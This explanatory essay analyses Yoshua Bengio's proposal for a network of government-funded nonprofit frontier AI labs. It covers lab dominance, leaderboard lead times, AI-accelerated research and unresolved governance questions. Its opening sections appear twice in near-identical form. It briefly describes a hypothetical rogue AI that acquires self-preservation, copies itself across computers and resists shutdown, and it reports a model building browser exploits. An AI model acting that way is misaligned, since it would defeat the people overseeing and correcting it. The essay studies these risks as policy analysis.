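# Several government-funded nonprofit frontier AI labs as a check on a single dominant system

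## Frontier labs and the danger of one dominant system

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) system that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation able to train one. In late 2026, the leading frontier labs belong to private companies: OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed that democracies set up a network of independent nonprofit labs alongside the existing frontier labs. Governments would provide most of the funding, and the labs would build AI to defend people against dangerous AI and share their results with each other. Bengio wanted several labs because he feared what could happen if one system, company or state got far ahead of the others. The case for funding them publicly depends on whether one lab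 could get so far ahead that nobody could catch it and, if so, whether competition between companies already prevents this.

### The basic terms

Computers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a huge body of data. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in operations (FLOP), chips or chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 flagship. The location of the chips limits who can build a frontier model. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

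The big American labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Bogaart and colleagues describe how one such model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could be misused. Epoch's researchers had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. In an offline test, with no human help, it built webpages that could read files off a visitor's computer through six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 per version. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Z.ai cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

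Misalignment is a gap between what someone wants from an AI system and what the system pursues. Bengio compares it to a contract. Nobody can write down everything they expect of a contractor, so a clever contractor can meet every written term and still leave the client unhappy. A recommendation system that hits every target its operator set while polarising its users is a mild case.

Bengio uses "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. Examples would include a system that terrorists direct to launch a bioweapon, and one that accidentally acquires a goal of self-preservation, copies itself between computers and resists being shut down.

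A single point of failure is one part whose failure brings down the whole system, like the only power cable into a hospital. Bengio worries about a lab that makes an important discovery and keeps it secret. If that lab then loses control of the AI it builds, no one else will have an equally strong system to counter it.

### How one system could become dominant

Bengio fears that a rogue AI, or a small group controlling an obedient one, could become too powerful for anyone else to match. A lab, a state or a regulator could bring this about.

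A frontier lab could become dominant by using AI to speed up its own AI research, even if nobody there intends it. Engineers at these labs use their newest model to write code and run experiments, which helps them build a better model and then work faster still. Rivals with weaker models get less help from them. If this effect is strong enough, a lead of a few weeks grows instead of shrinking. The lab can also keep its best model in-house so that competitors cannot rent it.

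A state could gain control of a single dominant AI system by taking over the leading labs or by building a lab of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers expect the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be able to take over the world. A government that believes this has a strong reason to hurry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues oppose such a race because a rival might win it, it might start a war, and the racers might lose control of the AI. They also note the view that spies would soon wipe out any lead, which would make this route to dominance much less worrying.

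Bengio worries about any single country holding the most advanced systems, even a friendly democracy. If a political crisis crippled its democracy, the new rulers would inherit tools for surveillance, policing and war that no other country could counter. He also thinks authoritarian governments are more likely to handle the technology unsafely, because nobody around a dictator can tell him he is wrong.

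Regulators could produce the same concentration while trying to make AI safer. They might allow only licensed firms to build the most powerful models and ban publishing the weights. Fewer people could then misuse the models, but the licensed firms would face no new competitors, and Bengio warns that whoever controls those firms could hold "dangerously excessive power". This risk is a difficulty for anyone who favours strict rules, as Bengio does, and it is one reason he cares so much about who runs the labs and for what purpose.

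The companies already restrict access to some models without any licensing law. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Anthropic's public flagship, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use it. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. The caution is therefore understandable, but it lets a private company decide who can use the best tools to defend themselves.

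### How long leads have lasted

Since early 2024, no lab has taken the lead and kept it, which is some evidence that none is on its way to dominance.

Epoch combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI went back through the scores and noted each time a new model took first place. GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. Half of those held the lead for about seven weeks or less. The longest reigns were these:

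| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure makes the contest look more open than it was, because Epoch counted models and the danger concerns labs. When o1 replaced o1-mini, OpenAI kept the lead, and the two models together held first place for 194 days. Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores by lab, counts 12 handovers from one lab to another between GPT-4 and November 2026. Since GPT-4 lost first place, each lab's turn in first place has lasted roughly three months on average.

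Some of the changes in leader may also be noise, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Using a newer method that gives probabilities, Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. Counting only clear wins would make the reigns somewhat longer, but the top labs would often be too close to separate.

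The lead has kept changing hands since June. In September GPT-6 Astra topped the index. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so the two rankings differ on which company it overtook. By 18 November OpenAI and Google had both released new flagship models.

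Open-weight models provide a second measure, which is how far everyone else trails the leaders. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test was generous to open-weight models, which counted as level if they came out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical re-runs. Requiring a strictly higher score increases the gap to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may be widening a little. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

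I think this is good evidence that no lab has had a runaway lead so far, but it has one serious limitation. Epoch can only rank models with published test results, and it says that leading labs do not always release their best models, so a lab could be further ahead than any public ranking shows.

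## Frontier labs and the danger of one dominant system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that can train one. In late 2026 the leading frontier labs belong to private companies: OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed that democracies set up a network of independent nonprofit labs alongside the existing frontier labs. Governments would provide most of the funding, and the labs would build AI to defend people against dangerous AI and share their results with each other. He wanted several labs because he feared what could happen if one system, company or state got far ahead of the rest. The case for spending public money on this depends on whether one lab could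 get so far ahead that nobody could catch it and, if so, whether competition between companies already prevents that.

### The basic terms

To train a model, computers adjust its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output fits a huge body of data. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in operations (FLOP), chips or chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its flagship model in 2023. The location of the chips limits who can build a frontier model. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

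The big American labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Bogaart and colleagues describe how one such model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could be misused. Epoch's researchers had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. In an offline test, with no human help, it built webpages that could read files off a visitor's computer for six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Z.ai cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

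Misalignment is a gap between what someone wants from an AI system and what the system pursues. Bengio compares it to a contract. Nobody can write down everything they expect of a contractor, so a clever contractor can meet the written terms and still leave the client unhappy. A mild case is a recommendation system that meets every target its operator set but polarises its users in the process.

Bengio uses "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. Examples would include a system that terrorists direct to launch a bioweapon, and one that picks up a goal of self-preservation by accident, copies itself between computers and resists attempts to shut it down.

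Bengio worries that one lab could become a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole. The lab might make an important discovery and tell nobody. If it then lost control of the system it built, no one else would have an equally powerful system to counter it.

### How one system could become dominant

Bengio fears a rogue AI, or a small group controlling an obedient one, that nobody else can match. A lab, a state or a regulator could bring this about.

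A frontier lab could become dominant without planning to, by using its own models to speed up AI research. Its engineers use their newest model to write code and run experiments, which helps them build a better model, which speeds up the research further. Rivals with weaker models get less help from them. If this effect is strong enough, a lead of a few weeks grows instead of shrinking. The lab can also keep its best model in-house so that competitors cannot rent it.

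A state could gain control of a single dominant AI system by taking over the leading labs or by building a lab of its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some writers expect that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. A government that believes this has a strong reason to hurry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues oppose such a race because a rival might win it, it might start a war, and the racers might lose control of the AI. They also note the view that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. If that is true, this route to dominance is much less worrying.

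Bengio worries about democracies as well as authoritarian states. If one democracy alone held the most advanced systems and a political crisis then crippled its democratic institutions, the new rulers would inherit tools for surveillance, policing and war that no other country could counter. He also thinks authoritarian governments are more likely to handle the technology unsafely, because a dictator has no checks on his mistakes.

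Regulators could produce the same concentration while trying to make AI safer. If only licensed firms could build the most powerful models, and publishing the weights were banned, fewer people could misuse the models. But the licence holders would face no new competitors, and Bengio warns that whoever controls those firms could hold "dangerously excessive power". This risk complicates the case for regulation, which he supports, and is one reason he cares so much about who runs the labs and for what purpose.

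Frontier labs already choose who can use some of their models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Anthropic's public flagship but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only customers vetted by Anthropic can use it. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. Caution is understandable, but it lets a private company decide who can use the best tools to defend themselves.

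### How long leads have lasted

A lab on its way to dominance should take the lead and keep it. Since early 2024 no lab has managed that.

Epoch combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI went back through the scores and noted each time a new model took first place. GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest reigns were these:

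| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure overstates how open the competition was, because Epoch counted models and the danger is that one lab will dominate. When o1 replaced o1-mini, for example, OpenAI kept the lead, which lasted 194 days across the two models. Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores by lab, counts 12 handovers from one lab to another between GPT-4 and November 2026. Since GPT-4 lost first place, a lab's lead has lasted roughly three months on average.

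Some of these changes in the lead may also be noise. Epoch treats any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is smaller than the scores' uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues, using a newer method that gives probabilities, put the chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. Counting only clear wins would make leads last somewhat longer, but the top labs would often be too close to separate.

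The lead has kept changing since June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so the two rankings differ on which company it beat. TecAdmin records that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

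Another measure is how far the leaders are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test favored open-weight models, counting one as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of the statistical re-runs. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may be widening a little. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills.

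All this is good evidence against a runaway lead so far, but it has a serious gap. Epoch can rank only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading labs do not always release their best models, so a lab could be further ahead than any public ranking shows.

### Whether AI-driven research will change the pattern

The best look behind the public rankings is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for danger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal test scores, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index gives a factor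 of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it.

Outsiders could not see part of this speed-up. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, but METR's is higher because it includes models the company has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

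METR acknowledges that the estimate is shaky. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The tests are weighted towards tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

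How far could such a speed-up go? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a mathematical model of the feedback. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The economists ask when progress would keep speeding up with no extra researchers and no extra chips, and they call that self-sustaining acceleration. In their baseline model it happens when

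$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a given period, and *C* is the capability of the models. The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The product measures the feedback that AI adds, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find further improvements faster.

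With invented values of 0.5 for the first term and 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two, the total is 0.92, and the growth rate falls over time. If the 0.7 rises to 0.9 because models help more with research, the total becomes 1.04, and the growth rate rises by itself.

Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback becomes self-sustaining when each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate 9% for the period since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also list possible obstacles, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or models that quickly get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement.

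This is consistent with METR's finding, because a lab can work twice as fast with AI help and still slow down if it stops adding people and chips. The two are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR. But 15% is the wrong threshold for judging dominance, because a lab can pull away from its rivals without any self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up more than they do for long enough.

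Nobody outside the labs can yet tell whether that is happening. The lower factor of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic is accelerating faster than its competitors, or only that the estimate depends heavily on which models are included. OpenAI is certainly using the same methods. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If all the leading labs speed up together, none of them pulls ahead. Even then, a short lead matters more than it did, because at twice the old pace a lab makes as much progress in seven weeks as it used to make in fourteen.

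### The objection from private competition

An obvious objection to Bengio's plan is that governments would spend a great deal to copy something the market provides for free. Investors already fund several frontier labs, which overtake each other every few months.

Bengio grants that a company can raise money faster than a nonprofit. His first reply is that competing companies hide their discoveries from each other, and that one hidden discovery could be enough to create a single point of failure. The redactions in METR's report are a clear example, since Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also cited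 commercial sensitivity. Bengio largely agrees with the safety part of McCandlish's argument, since he also wants advances in AI capabilities kept from the wider world, but his labs would tell each other about them.

So far, the companies' leads have been short, which counts against this reply. Rivals have found whatever the companies were hiding, or something as good, within months. Secrecy becomes dangerous only if a future discovery gives its owner an advantage that compounds before anyone else catches up. The evidence on AI-driven research makes that more plausible than it was in 2023, but it is still a forecast.

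Bengio also argues that investors push companies to put market share ahead of safety. His example is an AI that cannot act by itself, which would be safer but which a company could sell for far fewer uses. A company that wants to dominate its market will therefore build AI that can act by itself. Anthropic could now test this argument. ETV Bharat reports that it is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the whole industry to slow down. Companies can clearly see the danger, but it is much less clear whether they can act on it when shareholders expect growth, and more competition would not obviously help.

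The reply that depends least on forecasts is that the leading labs are all in the United States. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from there, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Chinese labs provide competition from outside, but they answer to the kind of government Bengio trusts least. Rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well stop any one of them from dominating the other two, but it offers no protection against the US government, whose laws and emergency powers reach all three.

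## What Bengio proposed in 2023

Between July and September 2023, Bengio described the network in three texts, written for US senators, a US advisory committee and the readers of a journal on democracy. The design became more definite with each text. Some of the most concrete details, such as which countries might start the network, come from his spoken answers.

### From the testimony to the essay

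Bengio (2023) made three recommendations in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023. First, he wanted national and international regulation, with independent audits and criminal penalties for developing AI with dangerous capabilities. Second, he wanted much more research on AI safety, with the results open to everyone. Third, he wanted several "highly secure and decentralized laboratories" to develop countermeasures that would protect people from a rogue AI or from criminals who use AI as a weapon. Several governments would supervise the labs jointly.

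The labs were a backup in case regulation failed. At the hearing, Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He did not explain how he reached this figure, so it shows little more than his confidence in regulation. But regulation does not stop people who ignore it. In the essay, Bengio adds that some countries will have weak rules or none, that companies and armies may cut corners on safety, and that governments may write bad rules or write them too late. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short post introducing the essay, he asks whether the world should have a "plan B" and offers the network as his answer.

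The testimony is vague about who would run the labs and who would pay for them. Bengio wrote that the organisations should "ideally" be nonprofit and nongovernmental. He did not ask governments to provide most of the money, and he did not limit membership to democracies.

Nine days later he was firmer and dropped the word "ideally". Bengio (2023) summarised the essay, which he had submitted to the *Journal of Democracy*, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, written for a 3 August meeting of a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. He wrote that the labs should be nonprofit and independent, that governments should provide most of the money, and that the members should be democracies. He compared the labs to university labs, except that they would do classified work, share it only with each other, and have enough money to pool expensive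 computers and attract talented staff.

The journal published the essay in September. In it, Bengio added a proposal to ban using the labs' AI to gain military or economic dominance. He also made his boldest claim, that a rogue AI from one lab would face several good AIs at least as capable.

| | Testimony and hearing, 25 July | Comment, 3 August | Essay, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the labs | "Ideally" nonprofit and nongovernmental bodies | Independent nonprofits | Independent nonprofits |
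| Who pays | Governments should invest heavily, but he gives no share | Mostly governments | Mostly governments |
| Which countries | Allies, perhaps starting with Five Eyes or the G7 | Democracies, "maybe Five Eyes" | Democracies, with labs in many countries |
| Secrecy | Some research classified | Classified, shared only inside the network | Confidential, shared among the labs |
| Ban on seeking dominance | Not stated | Not stated for the labs | Yes |

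### How the network would work

The labs' single mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. Bengio reasons that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves will need help that is also smarter than they are. He imagines an army of AI "trolls" on social media, each studying the person it is trying to persuade, and a cyberattack by millions of viruses coordinated in ways no human team could devise. Existing defences are designed for human attackers. He therefore wants the labs to build AI that is smarter than any rogue AI, which would make them frontier labs themselves, with the costs and dangers that involves.

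The largest of those dangers is that a defensive AI goes rogue, either because someone takes control of it or because its operators lose control. Bengio admits that nobody knows how to build a system guaranteed to be safe. But in the testimony he also wanted governments to ban powerful AI systems that are "not convincingly safe". He never says whether the ban would apply to the labs. If it did, they could not use their main product until they had solved the safety problem. If it did not, governments would be letting the labs do something forbidden to everyone else.

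Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified beside Bengio, suggested a defence that might not need a smarter AI. Computers today run almost any program unless it looks like a virus. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell would reverse this, so that a computer would run a program only if it could first prove the program safe. Anyone trying to get round the controls would have to develop their own hardware, which he thought would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Russell offered this as an addition to Bengio's approach, but if it worked, a rogue AI would have far fewer computers to spread to, and matching its intelligence would matter less.

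#### Secrecy

Bengio wants the labs to keep their defensive methods confidential because a rogue AI could read any that were published and design its attack to defeat them. Keeping advances in capabilities secret should also put the labs ahead of a rogue AI, since he thinks whoever builds one will probably start from the latest published research.

This argument applies better to terrorists than to frontier companies. A company that loses control of its best model may have built it on discoveries that no one else, including the network's labs, has made. The labs would then have to match the company's research as well as protect their own research.

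Safety research, which Bengio mostly wants to share widely, is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Bengio (2024) later gave an example in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. A good safety guardrail has to predict whether an action will cause harm, but an AI that predicts better is also more capable.

Bengio called the secret research "classified" in July and August 2023, but "confidential" in the essay. Any nonprofit can keep its research confidential, but classification is a legal status that governments control, and they decide who gets clearance to see the material. If the research were classified, each host government would have a say over whom its lab could hire and what the lab could send abroad.

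#### Work with national security agencies

The labs would work closely with the security agencies of the member countries. In his comment to the advisory committee, Bengio explains that the agencies can help the labs understand threats and weak points, and can put the resulting defences in place across a country. Computer viruses and diseases cross borders, so several governments may have to coordinate these defences. Bengio also told the senators that the work needs experts on national security and on biological and chemical weapons as well as AI researchers.

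Bengio would forbid the labs from using AI for military or economic dominance, because that would encourage an arms race, but he does not extend the rule to the agencies that receive their work. Defensive knowledge is often useful for attack. GLM 5.3, for example, built its attacks on Firefox by studying security fixes. An agency with a defensive AI that finds weaknesses in its own country's power grid could also use it to look for weaknesses in another country's grid.

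#### The umbrella organisation and the rest of the world

A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs and set their rules and safety standards. It might also pool their computers and part of their funding. Bengio wants it to work with a global body that sets safety standards for every country, including non-democracies. The labs would probably share some of their safety methods with all countries. He suggests a link with an institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries do not gain power at the expense of the Global South.

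Bengio told the senators that the United States should agree on safety measures with China and develop countermeasures with its allies. China would therefore help to write the safety rules but have no part in the labs. In his comment, Bengio wanted talks with China to come first. He hoped each side would promise not to use powerful AI to attack the other militarily or to destabilise its government or economy. It may be hard to negotiate such a promise while building a secret network that excludes China. The Chinese government would have to trust that the network's AI was only for defence, and secrecy would make that difficult to check.

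#### Useful by-products

If the labs make discoveries that help, for example, in medicine or against climate change, Bengio wants them to share the safe ones with universities and companies so that everyone benefits. Someone would have to judge which discoveries are safe to release. Bengio warns in the testimony that an AI trained on molecular biology to design medicines can also design a biological or chemical weapon.

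### Why he wanted several labs

Bengio wanted protection in case a democracy with advanced AI collapsed. He asked the senators for a "resilient system of partners", so that if one became a bad actor, the others would still be there. In the essay, he says the remaining countries would have comparable AI power and could maintain a balance. But the labs would have been sharing their results, so the new rulers of the collapsed democracy would keep everything it had received.

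Bengio limits the coalition to democracies partly because he thinks they make better decisions, which he explains with an analogy from machine learning. Systems that learn by maximum likelihood use only the explanation that best fits the data, while Bayesian systems keep every plausible explanation and give each a weight. Bengio thinks a dictator is like the first kind of system because he is too sure of his own view, and a democracy is closer to the second. The analogy is not evidence that democracies decide better, and they can also agree on a mistake, especially if they rely on the same experts.

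Another reason for having several labs is that nobody knows which approach to safe AI will work. In the testimony, Bengio argues that a network of labs following different ideas would probably be more efficient than a single research centre. He expects the labs to compete a little and build on each other's progress, as university researchers do, and notes that the first advances behind deep learning came mainly from a few labs. That is a reasonable precedent for trying several ideas at once, but those groups could test their ideas cheaply and publish the results for anyone to check. A frontier lab may need a huge, expensive training run to test one idea, and the network would keep its results secret.

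Having several labs would also remove the single point of failure. Bengio claimed that if one lab accidentally produced a rogue AI, that AI would face several good AIs at least as capable. This depends on the labs having shared their progress before the accident and on the other AIs still being safe when it happens.

Bengio's last reason is that "a single strong-handed authority" over every lab would itself be a single point of failure, so he wants the labs to be independent. But his umbrella organisation looks rather like such an authority, since it would write the safety standards for every lab and might control their computers. A bad standard would affect all the labs at once. A weak umbrella organisation, though, could not enforce the ban on seeking dominance. Bengio needs a body between the two, and he does not describe how much power it should have.

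### Why he rejected companies and governments

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted a new US agency for AI and asked the witnesses whether it should develop countermeasures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Bengio agreed that the research was needed but wanted different organisations to do it. He said they should not be for-profit, because making money should not be mixed with an aim that has to be "single minded". He also told the senators to do the work with allies.

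Bengio was open to companies doing safety work. When Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Bengio proposed incentives for companies as well as direct investment in nonprofits. But he objected to having investors in charge of the defence against rogue AI.

Bengio also fears that a government paying for a lab would want something in return, such as better weapons, an economic advantage over other countries or a way to weaken its political opponents at home. He proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together so that they can rule out such aims from the start.

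Joint funding should work well against aims that the members do not share. If the United States tried to use the network to help American companies beat French ones, France would have every reason to object. Joint funding offers much less protection against a shared aim. If all the members wanted a military advantage over China, none would have reason to object, and the ban on seeking dominance would depend on the labs' willingness to refuse their funders.

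The labs would be nongovernmental, but governments would provide most of their funding, help decide which threats mattered and put the defences into use. That would probably leave the labs to decide whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and whether to refuse a request. Bengio asks for governance rules to protect that freedom, but he does not draft them.

### What he left open

Bengio never says how many labs there should be. In the essay he warns against leaving the research to "just one or a handful of countries", but at the hearing he had suggested two small groups as a starting point, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). He thought these groups would include most of the relevant expertise. Both include the United States, which has most of the world's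 AI compute, and he does not explain how the other labs would keep up with the American one.

Bengio gives no budget either. In his written testimony, he compares the effort he wants with the space programme and the development of nuclear technology. In his spoken remarks, he asked for at least as much money as the world was investing in making AI more capable. Russell said at the same hearing that start-ups trying to build human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, and that no government agency could match this. By Russell's figure, Bengio's target would have been about $120 billion a year in 2023. Bengio wanted the money for safety work of every kind, and did not say how much should go to the labs.

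Bengio does not say who would vote in the umbrella organisation. Member countries might have one vote each or votes in proportion to their funding, and the labs or the global body might have seats. If countries had equal votes, small ones could outvote the one that supplied most of the chips. Votes in proportion to funding could let the United States control a network that Bengio designed to protect the world from any single country. Requiring unanimity would avoid both problems, but a member whose democracy had collapsed could then block any action against it.

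It is also unclear who could order the use of a defensive AI. Bengio expects the labs and the national agencies to deploy defences together. If the Canadian lab detected a rogue AI copying itself through computers in Germany and Japan, it might need permission from both governments, from the umbrella organisation or from nobody. A fast attack would leave little time to ask, but if the lab could act alone, a handful of people could release a superhuman AI into other countries' computers.

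The last gap is that Bengio sets no penalty for a lab that fails a safety audit. In the testimony, he suggests that auditors could check the labs against safety rules set by the participating governments and the international community. The umbrella organisation could presumably cut off a lab's money and its access to shared computers. That would hurt a lab that still needed to train its next model, but a lab that already had a dangerous model could keep the weights and run them elsewhere, perhaps with its own government's help.

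Bengio says that the network would need an appropriate governance structure, but he does not specify its voting rules or who could deploy its AI systems. A short essay does not have to settle these details. They would determine whether the network spread power or concentrated it, though, so nobody can judge the proposal on that point until they are specified.

### How his position has changed

Bengio kept the idea of protective AI when he revised his testimony for publication as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). In the abstract, he still asks for classified research on AI that can protect people from bad actors and other AI systems. He also calls for strong democratic control of powerful AI, whether companies or governments hold it.

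Bengio made a bigger change in his security paper of October 2024. In 2023 he had proposed the labs as a plan B, to defend people against dangerous AI that someone else had built. In 2024 he also treated them as possible developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental skills, and of the superintelligence that might follow. He argued that the organisations developing these systems should be funded by governments but kept at arm's length from them, and he suggested a network of such organisations in different countries to decentralise power further.

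He had also become more open to government control. He writes that frontier AI is entirely in private hands and that a transition will be necessary. He raises the possibility of a partnership in which most frontier work takes place under a secure government umbrella and companies sell safe products based on it. He thinks this would help against all the dangers he lists, including the abuse of power. This is surprising because he warned in the essay that governments might use AI against their political opponents. He still wants multilateral checks, which he says must prevent, among other things, a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes full power.

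Bengio's model for an arm's-length organisation is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He calls CERN nongovernmental, although its member states govern it through a council. His use of "nongovernmental" therefore allows much more government control than a reader of the 2023 essay would probably expect.

From 2025 he described the aim more broadly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, records his call to manage advanced AI as a global public good instead of leaving it solely to markets and rivalry between states. In slides from the same year, Bengio also asks for treaties and technology to verify that countries obey them. He presents his nonprofit, LawZero, as one of many efforts the world needs.

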